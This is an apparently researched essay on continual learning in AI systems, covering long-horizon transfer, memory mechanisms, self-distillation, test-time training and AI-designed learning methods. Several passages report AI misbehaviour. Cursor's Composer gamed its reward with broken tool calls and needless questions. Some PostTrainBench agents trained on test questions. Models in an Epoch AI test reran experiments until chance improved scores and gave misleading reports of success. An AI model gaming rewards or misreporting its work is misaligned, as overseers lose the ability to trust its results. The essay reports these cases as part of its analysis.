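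*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies the same kind of transfer in agents that learn to reach nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. The transfer should work when the best first move toward a distant goal is also the best first move toward some nearer point on the way. For example, a traveller going from London to Edinburgh can begin by going to York.

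Transfer can fail badly when later steps do not look like earlier ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model of the same size as Kim and colleagues' learned from worked examples to complete four-step tasks perfectly. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history of the preceding steps, its choices after the fourth step were right only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks. Its individual decisions had become worse, so accumulating mistakes do not fully explain the failures.

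Longer tasks in that study also gave the model more and larger files to track, so the number of steps may not have caused the result. Training directly at the longer lengths changed the result, which agrees with Amodei's view that a model should train at the length at which it will be used.

### Chains of school problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. They linked problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, by using the answer to one as a number in the next. In one chain, the answer to the first problem is the $10 a babysitter earns. Ten times this is the price of a wallet in the second problem, where the model has to work out how much more money a girl needs to buy it. That answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third problem. They scored the model only on the last answer.

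The researchers trained a model with three billion weights on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. They compared this curriculum with other ways of using the same amount of compute. The table shows the percentage of chains the model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
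| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems improved the model's accuracy on them but hardly affected its accuracy on chains of problems. With 86.8% accuracy on single problems, it would have solved about 75% of pairs if its mistakes were independent, but it solved 37%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the probability of getting step j right, given that all earlier steps were right, as p × σⱼ, where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is how reliably the model keeps track of earlier results at step j. Training on short tasks can raise p without raising σⱼ much.

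*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* puts more weight on single-step accuracy and how small gains in it compound. Its tests give the model the plan and the knowledge it needs, so that they measure only execution. The two positions are compatible if the accuracy that compounds is the model's accuracy partway through a long task, which can be much lower than its accuracy on the same problem alone.

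The curriculum worked because each stage helped with the next. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains of four. Training on chains of up to four raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%, and training on chains of five then added less than one percentage point. The final model was still unreliable on chains of six to eight, solving 2% to 4% of them, up from almost none. But it did much better than the original model on these lengths when both had 128 attempts at each chain, so it had probably learned something new about handling long chains.

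Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, and its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. Its score on a test of understanding long documents rose only from 35.0% to 37.9%, and its score on geometry problems fell slightly.

Motwani and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of this training. If a developer trains only at the full length H, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with H. With a curriculum that trains at every length up to and including H, it grows only in proportion to H, assuming the model doesn't forget shorter chains as it moves to longer ones. In a further experiment, moderate shifts towards more short chains and fewer long ones left accuracy about the same, although training took more compute. This supports doing most training on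 short tasks and a little on long ones, but gives less support to leaving the long ones out.

Researchers have begun to use similar methods on larger tasks. *R-Horizon* (2025) also joins existing problems together to test and train reasoning models. *KLong* (2026) deals with tasks too long for the context window. It first cuts long examples into pieces the model can learn from, then uses reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits.

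The length of training examples can also affect when an agent stops. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on examples of different lengths. Those trained at 4,000 tokens tended to stop too early, while those trained at 16,000 often continued after they had a working answer and sometimes broke it while trying to fix a formatting detail. On one task, the 8,000-token agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average, while the 16,000-token agent succeeded in three and took 23. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that training on longer examples can teach an agent to persist without teaching it when to stop.

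### Remembering over millions of tokens

Memory mechanisms have kept working on much longer tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained language models to read long documents with a context window of only about 8,000 tokens. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and after each chunk it replaces its memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens, written in ordinary text. At the end, it answers a question using only the memory.

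People designed this procedure, and reinforcement learning taught the model what to write. The model received a reward for a correct final answer, and the update applied that reward to every memory it had written, so a correct answer could reinforce a good note written many chunks earlier. The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long (12 chunks), and the longest test documents were 3.5 million tokens long (700 chunks). The scores below are percentages of correct answers on a test that hides the relevant passages among irrelevant ones.

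| Model | 7,000 tokens | 56,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7 billion weights | 81.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| MemAgent, 14 billion weights | 80.5 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller MemAgent's starting model | 52.3 | 44.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, built for a million tokens | 61.7 | 55.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | Not tested |

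The smaller MemAgent's accuracy fell by about nine percentage points as the documents became 500 times longer. If every replacement of the memory had the same chance of spoiling the answer, that chance would be about 1 in 5,700. With the same reading procedure but no reinforcement learning, accuracy fell substantially as documents grew. The trained models also worked when one relevant passage was at the beginning of the document and another at the end.

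This is strong evidence that a model that learns to keep notes while reading 12 chunks can continue doing so for 700. The task is easier because the question is in the context window from the start, so the model knows what to look for as it reads. An assistant in its first month at a company doesn't know what questions it will face in its sixth. The documents also stay the same, whereas a company's prices and rules change, making some old notes wrong.

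Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, asked why memory sometimes fails beyond the training length. They studied Mamba-2 and similar networks, which compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. At each token, the state changes according to

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where hₜ is the state, xₜ is the new input, and Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add. Nothing in this rule limits the length of the text, but models trained on 2,048 tokens often became much worse at predicting the next word beyond that point.

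Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose the unexplored states hypothesis, which says that models fail on longer texts because the state reaches values that didn't occur in training. During training, the state always starts at zero and changes over only 2,048 tokens. In one small Mamba-2 model, the typical size of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. The models that failed also depended too heavily on the first few tokens. Training on more data at the same short length made the problem worse.

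If the hypothesis is right, the network needs practice with late states and may not need long texts. The researchers tested this by starting each training text from the state left over from an unrelated text. The models they tested could handle 32,000 tokens after 100 updates and 128,000 after 500 updates (about 0.1% of the original training). Starting from random noise worked much less well, especially in the larger models, presumably because the noise didn't resemble the states that real text produces. The ELO method for learned optimizers similarly resumes training from late, difficult points.

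A model can predict words well at token 128,000 using only the recent text, so good predictions there don't prove that it remembers anything from token 1,000. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore also tested tasks that require old information. After training with noise matched to realistic states, a model with 780 million weights could find a five-digit number anywhere in a text of 256,000 tokens, although it had trained on texts of only 2,048. Copying, which requires a fixed-size state to hold a whole sequence rather than one number, was harder. Small models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens had to reproduce sequences of 300, and starting from leftover states raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

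### What METR's time horizons measure

The experiments so far use small models and artificial tasks. METR tests the strongest released models on realistic software work and reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. David Rein of METR says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR has people with relevant expertise try many of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the times for the other tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which file probably contains a password, take seconds. One of the longer tasks, repairing a neural network in which someone has scrambled the representations of words, takes an engineer about eight hours.

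The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which is closer to the faster pace some analysts see since 2024. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, more than double the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. At that starting point, the horizon would reach roughly 30 hours by November if it doubled every seven months, or 60 hours if it doubled every four.

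By then the old tasks could no longer separate the best models well. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

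The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times had a systematic error about as large as the usual difference between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

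These results show that released models can carry out much longer jobs than they could a year or two ago. They are weak evidence of transfer, because developers have also been training on longer tasks. They are also weak evidence about learning, because a model can finish a 12-hour task in far less than 12 hours and may do so with skills it had before it started. METR tries to leave expertise out of the measurement by timing people who already have it. If an engineer spent three years learning a field and then needs 12 hours for a job, METR counts only the 12 hours.

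Some long tasks do require learning along the way. To repair the scrambled network, a model has to run experiments and use the results. But the score depends on the repaired network, so it wouldn't change if the model forgot everything it discovered once the task ended. An assistant could have a 60-hour horizon on its first day at the company and the same horizon six months later.

According to AI Futures Project, METR's original study showed one sign that models were not learning during a task as people do. People could usually do better on a hard task by spending more time on it, while models stopped improving on tasks beyond their horizon. It suggests that people manage projects of any length by combining memory, organisation and planning with learning new skills as they need them. If AI systems acquired the same abilities, their horizons might start growing much faster. Faster growth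 would be indirect evidence that what models learn on short tasks helps them keep improving during long ones, but better planning or longer training could also cause it.

### Getting better with experience

Researchers have hardly tested whether an agent trained on short tasks keeps improving over a long series of them. But there is good evidence that models trained on short tasks can remember facts over longer ones, if they can recognise the facts as important when they read them. They can also carry out more steps than in training when later steps resemble earlier ones, though the evidence is mixed for steps that differ.

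A few studies measure how agents improve with experience, but they do not compare that improvement with the length of training. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated agents on AI research and development. In some experiments the agents could use experience from earlier work, which sometimes improved their results and sometimes made them worse. The agents were fairly good at carrying out a plan, and differed more in how well they chose an approach and responded to feedback. The paper suggests training models on paired examples of helpful and harmful experience, so that they learn when an old lesson applies. Continual Learning Bench (2026) also found that current agents do not reliably reuse what they have learned.

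*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide what to learn from its own experience. When its context fills up, the model writes questions and answers based on what has happened, including lessons for later. A human-written procedure then trains a small set of additional weights on them and clears the context. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its final result, which also teaches it to write better questions and answers. On tests of long conversations, web search and learning from supplied material, this method, called TMEM, beat agents that kept summaries or searched their old records.

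TMEM's weights change during a task, so its experience can affect later decisions without staying in the context. But a conversation test mostly measures whether the model can use what it was told earlier. A model could do very well on it without getting any faster at repeated work, such as preparing dozens of sets of accounts.

The nearest evidence on continued improvement comes from simpler learners. Some learned optimizers, and the small network that learned to choose among slot machines, kept working on tasks longer than the ones they trained on. These learners repeat a similar kind of update throughout a task, but an assistant would probably need to learn different things in its sixth month than in its first, because it should have learned the easy lessons by then.

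A direct test could work like the experiment with a hundred mathematical problems, but use an agent trained only on sequences of ten related tasks. Researchers would compare it with a copy that started every task fresh. If the agent's lead stopped growing around the tenth task, it would have learned to improve only over the length it trained on. The tasks would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and the researchers would need to shuffle their order between runs so that an easy stretch near the end did not look like learning.

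## What designed and partly designed mechanisms can do

Developers who want an assistant to learn today can use mechanisms that people have already written, from a file of reminders to procedures that change a model's weights every few hours. In other methods, people write part of the mechanism and gradient descent trains the rest. How well each method works is evidence about how much of the mechanism people need to write.

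### Notes and memory banks

The simplest written mechanism is a notes file. Many coding agents read one at the start of each session. The user or the agent can add to it, for example by noting that the tests fail unless a certain program is running. When the file gets too long to read every time, a developer can replace it with a memory bank, a searchable database of notes. Somebody then has to decide what the system writes down and when, and how it searches.

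*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) compared four human-designed memory systems. Trajectory retrieval keeps full records of past attempts and shows the agent the one from the most similar task. ReasoningBank has a language model extract lessons from each attempt and retrieves the lessons from the most similar task. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single sheet of advice that a language model updates after each attempt. G-Memory connects insights and key steps in a graph and follows the links to find relevant ones.

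The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with its weights frozen. It played four text-based games: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventures (TextWorld), puzzles in which the player can change the rules (Baba Is AI), and dungeons (MiniHack). In each game, the researchers filled the memory from one set of tasks, froze it, and tested the agent on other tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

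| Memory | ALFWorld | TextWorld | Baba Is AI | MiniHack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 60.5 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 41.1 |
| Trajectory retrieval | 80.0 | 67.0 | 30.9 | 16.7 | 48.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 67.1 | 56.1 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 40.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 78.6 | 57.8 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 46.5 |
| G-Memory | 74.8 | 68.8 | 26.2 | 14.2 | 46.0 |

Memory usually helped, but the crudest design, which kept a full record, had the best average, and each of the other three made the agent worse in at least one game. This may be because a full record lets the agent decide what matters after seeing the new task, when a lesson written in advance would already have left something out. Several of the differences, however, are within the noise between runs. In ALFWorld, success rates sometimes fell as the memory grew, probably because some of the recorded attempts were poor.

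The benefit also depends on the model. The best human design raised the average by 7.5 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, but by only 2.5 points, from 6.1% to 8.6%, with the weaker GPT-5-nano. Better models may therefore get more out of the same written mechanism.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel doubts that notes can build new skills. He imagines teaching the saxophone by having a student try it once, write down what went wrong, and pass the notes to another student who has never played. Byrnes also doubts that notes amount to understanding. The analogy is strongest for skills the model lacks. A model that already writes good code may only need to know that one of the company's tests fails at random, and a note can supply that fact.

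### Updating the weights from everyday use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, regularly updates the weights of its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It does this by reinforcement learning, using records of which suggestions people accepted and which they rejected. When Cursor described the system, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

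One Tab model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks, and released a new version every five hours. Such an agent can also be trained in simulation, but Cursor found users much harder to simulate than computers. According to daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit its scoring, sometimes by producing broken tool calls to avoid a negative reward or by asking unnecessary questions to put off an edit.

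People wrote every part of this mechanism, including the reward and the update rule. Its gains are modest, but they come from real work, where most of the research methods are still unproven. At one version every five hours, Composer would get nearly 900 updates in six months. But each update relies on reactions that arrive quickly, so code that a customer accepts today and regrets months later can still earn a reward.

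Patel points out a second limit, that every user gets the same updates. Gradient descent needs many examples, and Cursor gets them from millions of people who all teach one model the same thing. One company's accountant produces far fewer. Shared updates could teach the assistant that people dislike long explanations, but would be a poor way to teach it how that company's billing works.

### A model that teaches itself

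On-policy self-distillation is meant to help a model learn more from each piece of experience. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher has extra information in its context window. "On-policy" means the student learns from answers it wrote itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one unaided.

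Suppose the company assistant has finished a long session in which it learned that a certain client wants invoices in euros. The developer saves the session, c, and chooses a related request, x, such as a new invoice for the same client. The student writes an answer, y, without seeing the session. The teacher then goes through that answer with the session in its context. At each token, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to every possible next token. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to minimise

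average over t of D(q(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

where p is the student's prediction, q is the teacher's, and D measures the difference between them. Gradients flow only through the student. After enough requests, the student should act as if it remembered the session, and the developer can clear the context.

At the currency field, for example, the student might assign "dollars" a probability of 70% and "euros" 30%, while the teacher assigns them 5% and 95%. One common choice for D is Σ p ln(p/q), which here equals 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5. At the client's address, the session may not change the prediction, so the student and teacher agree and D is zero. The training therefore concentrates on what the session taught. Training on the transcript itself would also teach the model to reproduce greetings, typing errors and everything else in it.

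Patel sees two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning: nobody has to score the work, and the student gets feedback at every token instead of once at the end. But after the student makes a serious mistake, the teacher keeps giving feedback on an answer that the teacher would never have written. Patel mentions a possible remedy, which is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

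### What self-distillation gains and loses

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with an expert's example answer as the extra information. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a seven-billion-parameter model got 42% right unaided and 100% with a suitable example in its context, so training on the teacher's predictions could improve the model a lot. The teacher's predictions also stayed closer to the original model's than did those of a model trained directly on the examples, so learning from the teacher should limit the damage to old abilities.

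They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. The indirect questions in the table, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, require the new facts without asking for them.

| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
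| Training on questions and answers about them | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation nearly matched a model that was always given the right article. That model in effect had perfect search, which an assistant with six months of notes would not have.

The researchers then taught one model three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. When the model was trained directly on examples, its performance on each skill fell once it started the next. It largely kept the earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, although Shenfeld and colleagues say it still loses some previous abilities. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as direct training and took roughly four times as long.

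How well self-distillation works also depends on how well the model can already learn in context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with direct training, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. The method had trouble teaching a model to reason at length if it didn't already do so. Students also sometimes copied the teacher in starting answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training suppressed this.

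A larger study, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), reports less favourable results for self-distillation from 1,200 training runs with two models and five tasks. Models trained directly on examples still learned most of the new tasks best, but they lost 3 to 21 more points on tests of general ability than models trained by self-distillation. For the same amount of new learning, most versions of self-distillation kept more old ability than direct training did, but a developer who cares only about the new task may do better with direct training.

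Two of the tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One used base-nine arithmetic, and the other rotated every direction by 90 degrees, so that "down" meant left. On these tasks, the models learned much more when the teacher wrote the practice answers, with a median gain of eight points. A student's own answers stay close to what it already does and may never reach the point where the new rule matters. An assistant at a company with unusual conventions could have the same problem, and its developer would have to give up part of the "on-policy" design to fix it.

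People must also choose how quickly the teacher follows the student. After each training step, the teacher's weights become

θ_teacher ← (1 − α)θ_teacher + αθ_student

If α is zero, the teacher never changes. A moving teacher takes on the student's improvements but also its mistakes. With one of the models, learning improved as α rose, then got worse beyond a point that differed between tasks. At α = 0.25, the highest value in the study, the model did no better on any task than before training, and it did worse on some. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether the teacher should move, and Zuin and colleagues think this may be because those studies used different values of α.

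Self-distillation might offer a way around Byrnes's objection that a frozen model can't absorb a whole linear algebra textbook. The model could study matrices in context, train itself on what it learned, and then start the chapter on eigenvectors with better weights. This would work only if the model could learn each step in context, because the teacher can't pass on an idea it didn't understand. The experiment with three skills shows that learning one skill need not erase another, but it doesn't settle Byrnes's doubt that models can develop new concepts by training on their own output. Chemistry and tool use have little to do with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning one skill helps with the next, as an assistant's first five months should help it learn faster in the sixth.

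A work session is also noisier than an expert's example. It contains false starts and bad advice, and the assistant may have drawn the wrong lesson. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work.

### Training the starting weights

In end-to-end test-time training, people write the update rule and an outer loop prepares the model to use it. The model reads a long text in pieces. After piece i, ordinary gradient descent changes some of its weights:

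Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss at predicting the words in that piece. The outer loop chooses the starting weights, W₀, so that the model predicts well after making these updates. It does this by differentiating through the updates, which requires gradients of gradients.

NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports results for test-time training in models with three billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. The method keeps the work per token constant, whereas in a standard transformer it grows with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, the method predicted text better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster. It kept its advantage as texts grew longer, while other designs with constant work per token got worse relative to the transformer.

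The result partly addresses Pope's worry that MAML, which also trains starting weights, may have succeeded because of good general features. In this comparison, adding the trained updates turned the worst design into the best, and the advantage lasted through long texts, which suggests that the model was learning something useful as it read.

At Cotra's rate of about five tokens per subjective second, however, 128,000 tokens is only seven hours of experience. NVIDIA also reports that the method ran 35 times faster than a standard transformer at two million tokens, but this measures speed, not how much the model learned. With texts of 8,000 tokens, the outer loop of training was 3.4 times slower than ordinary pretraining, partly because standard transformer software does not support gradients of gradients.

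NVIDIA compares test-time training to changing a brain and retrieval to keeping a notepad, and argues that productivity depends mostly on the brain. The evidence doesn't fully support this comparison. Predicting the next part of a document may only require picking up its topic, names and style, but an assistant has to remember something a client mentioned once and use it weeks later.

### Better predictions without usable memories

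In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this difference. They gave language models sentences containing made-up access codes. After each sentence, they made a single gradient update to a LoRA, a small set of additional weights attached to a frozen model. They then removed the sentence and asked the model for the code.

In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the update lowered the loss on the correct answer by 0.67, which would usually count as success. If that is an average over tokens, the probability of each correct token roughly doubled (e^0.67 ≈ 2). But the model never produced a correct code in 48 questions, and neither did models with four and eight billion parameters. If a model always writes its most likely token, raising the correct token's probability from one in a thousand to two in a thousand doesn't change its answer.

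A stronger update did create memories of the code, which the weaker one had not, but most of the model's other behaviour was lost. The smallest model now answered 35 of the 48 direct questions and 26 of the 48 reworded ones, but it passed only 14 of 144 checks of unrelated behaviour, down from 141.

The researchers also changed some codes and asked for the current one. After the weak update, the model gave neither the old code nor the new one in any of 72 cases. When a written memory replaced the old entry, the model gave only the new code in 68 cases and both codes in the other four. Retrieval from written memory can fail, though. A simple keyword search found the right entry every time in an easy test, but ranked it first in none of 48 cases when the database contained similar-looking decoys.

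Song and colleagues used ordinary models that no outer loop had prepared for the update, so these experiments do not show that end-to-end test-time training fails at recall. A trained starting point might make one small step much more useful. They argue that researchers should test for recall instead of inferring it from a lower loss. They looked at 24 papers and found that most, including the one on end-to-end test-time training, had evidence of adaptation to a text or a task but not of lasting memory. That paper reported that a standard transformer was much better than the end-to-end method at finding a specific detail in a long text.

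*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this problem objective mismatch, and lists it with drift and instability among the main risks of memories that a system writes by gradient descent. An outer loop could reduce the mismatch by scoring the model on questions asked later. The assistant would be asked in June about something it read in January, for example, so the tests would again take months.

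### Learning part of the update rule

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) leave more of the rule to training. They describe a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the large blocks of weights that store most long-term knowledge never change after training. They compare this to a person who keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

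Behrouz and colleagues' alternative uses blocks of weights that change at many different speeds. Blocks that change often forget quickly, while slower ones keep information longer. If a fast block loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one. Their model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns how to modify itself. People designed the arrangement of blocks and how often each one changes, while training shaped the starting weights and part of the update rule.

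Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in learning new languages, learning new categories one after another, answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and finding information in long texts. These tasks are closer to continual learning than next-word prediction, but they are still much shorter than a job. The researchers also focused on storing memories as they form, and left out the later stage in which a brain replays and reorganises them, often during sleep. That stage may be important for an assistant that has to turn months of separate events into a general understanding of a company.

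The slowest blocks also bring back the horizon problem. If a block changes only once every million tokens and the outer loop trains on texts of 128,000 tokens, the block never changes during a text, so the outer loop gets no information about how the block should change. People would have to write the rule for that block, borrow one from a faster block, or train the outer loop on longer texts.

TMEM used a human-written procedure to turn study questions into weights. Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, instead uses a trained network for this kind of step. The network reads a document and produces the changes to a language model's weights in a single pass. People still choose the form of the changes, a LoRA, but training determines their content.

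Each test of the mechanism takes little compute, because the document is written in a single pass and an outer loop can immediately test the new weights with questions about it. This probably makes it one of the easier parts of a learning mechanism to train. The assistant would need more than that, because it would read thousands of documents, some of which would correct others. Learning to write one document into the weights provides no practice in combining the changes from hundreds of documents, or in removing a price list that went out of date in March.

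### A language model as the designer

Language models, like people and gradient descent, can now design memory mechanisms. Xiong and colleagues built ALMA, a system in which a language model writes new memory designs as computer code, and compared its designs with the human ones.

ALMA keeps an archive of every design it has tried, along with its score and a log of what happened. In each round, GPT-5 receives a few designs from the archive, studies what went wrong, proposes an improvement and writes the program. If the program crashes, GPT-5 gets up to three chances to fix it. An agent then uses the new memory in a game, and the result goes into the archive. ALMA is more likely to pick designs that scored well or that it has seldom tried to improve, but it can pick any of them. It produced 43 designs for each game in 11 rounds.

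GPT-5-mini completed 87.1% of the tasks in ALFWorld, 75.0% in TextWorld and 20.0% in MiniHack with the best ALMA designs, more than with any of the human designs. Its average across all four games was 53.9% with the ALMA designs and 48.6% with the best human design. According to the paper's abstract, ALMA won on every benchmark, but in Baba Is AI, GPT-5-mini completed 33.3% of the puzzles with ALMA and 38.0% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a human design. The scores are consistent with three attempts at each of 14 puzzles. If so, the difference is two successes in 42 and may well be chance.

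The designs suited their games, with those for ALFWorld and TextWorld storing details such as room layouts and object locations, and those for Baba Is AI and MiniHack storing general strategies. They also worked with a stronger model than GPT-5-nano, which ALMA had used to test them. In ALFWorld, a version of the search that always built on the best design so far scored 77.1% instead of 87.1%. Some useful ideas had first appeared in designs with mediocre scores.

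Part of Byrnes's argument about slow tests doesn't apply to ALMA. Choosing the best of 43 designs supplies only about 5.4 bits of information (log₂ 43), far too little to specify a working program. Nearly all the remaining information came from GPT-5, which was trained on human code and research and could use the logs to find out why a design had failed. Byrnes expected human programmers to work this way, but a language model can now do some of that work, at least for memory programs.

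People still made many of the design choices. They gave GPT-5 a template, based on common features of human designs, with one function for updating the memory and another for retrieving from it. They also chose the games and the score. The player's weights never changed. To reduce noise, they froze each memory before scoring it, so the search never rewarded a design for keeping its notes in order during long use. In a later test, the ALFWorld design kept updating its memory while the agent worked on unfamiliar tasks. It completed 84.1% of them, again doing better than the human designs. Xiong and colleagues would like ALMA to keep redesigning its memory during use, but testing every new design would take too many rollouts for their budget.

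### Whether models can invent a training method

Designing a mechanism that changes weights is harder, because every test requires a training run. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on an easier task, post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the human teams that had released the same models reached 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions.

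Agents have since become more capable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from rather vague instructions. But post-training can succeed with methods people have already invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model can invent a new method.

The test centered on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself using feedback on its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on. Epoch AI then compared their improvements with SDPO's.

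Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% after adjusting for the extra time and excluding gains from repeated runs. The method seems to have come from earlier work that Sol could see. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports gave a misleading impression of success.

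Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original even with the full paper in its context. The difficulty was therefore partly in inventing the idea and partly in making it work.

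This is one task, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. But it tests fairly directly whether AI systems can take over the design of learning mechanisms, because SDPO is a learning mechanism. The contrast with ALMA probably has a lot to do with how much computation the tests take and how reliable they are. ALMA could run a memory program in a game without training anything, and its logs showed where the program had failed. When a training run disappoints, the cause is much harder to find, and a small improvement may be luck. Replacing gradient descent with a language model doesn't remove that difficulty. For a mechanism meant to work for months, a designer of either kind would have few results to learn from and need to know which of them to trust.

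## What each route means for the oversight of systems that learn in use

If the company assistant keeps learning from its work, tests before release show only how it behaves at the start. By month six, its behaviour also depends on what it has read, what it has written down and which of its actions were rewarded. How much the developer can know about it by then depends partly on where its learning mechanism came from.

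### What developers can know in advance

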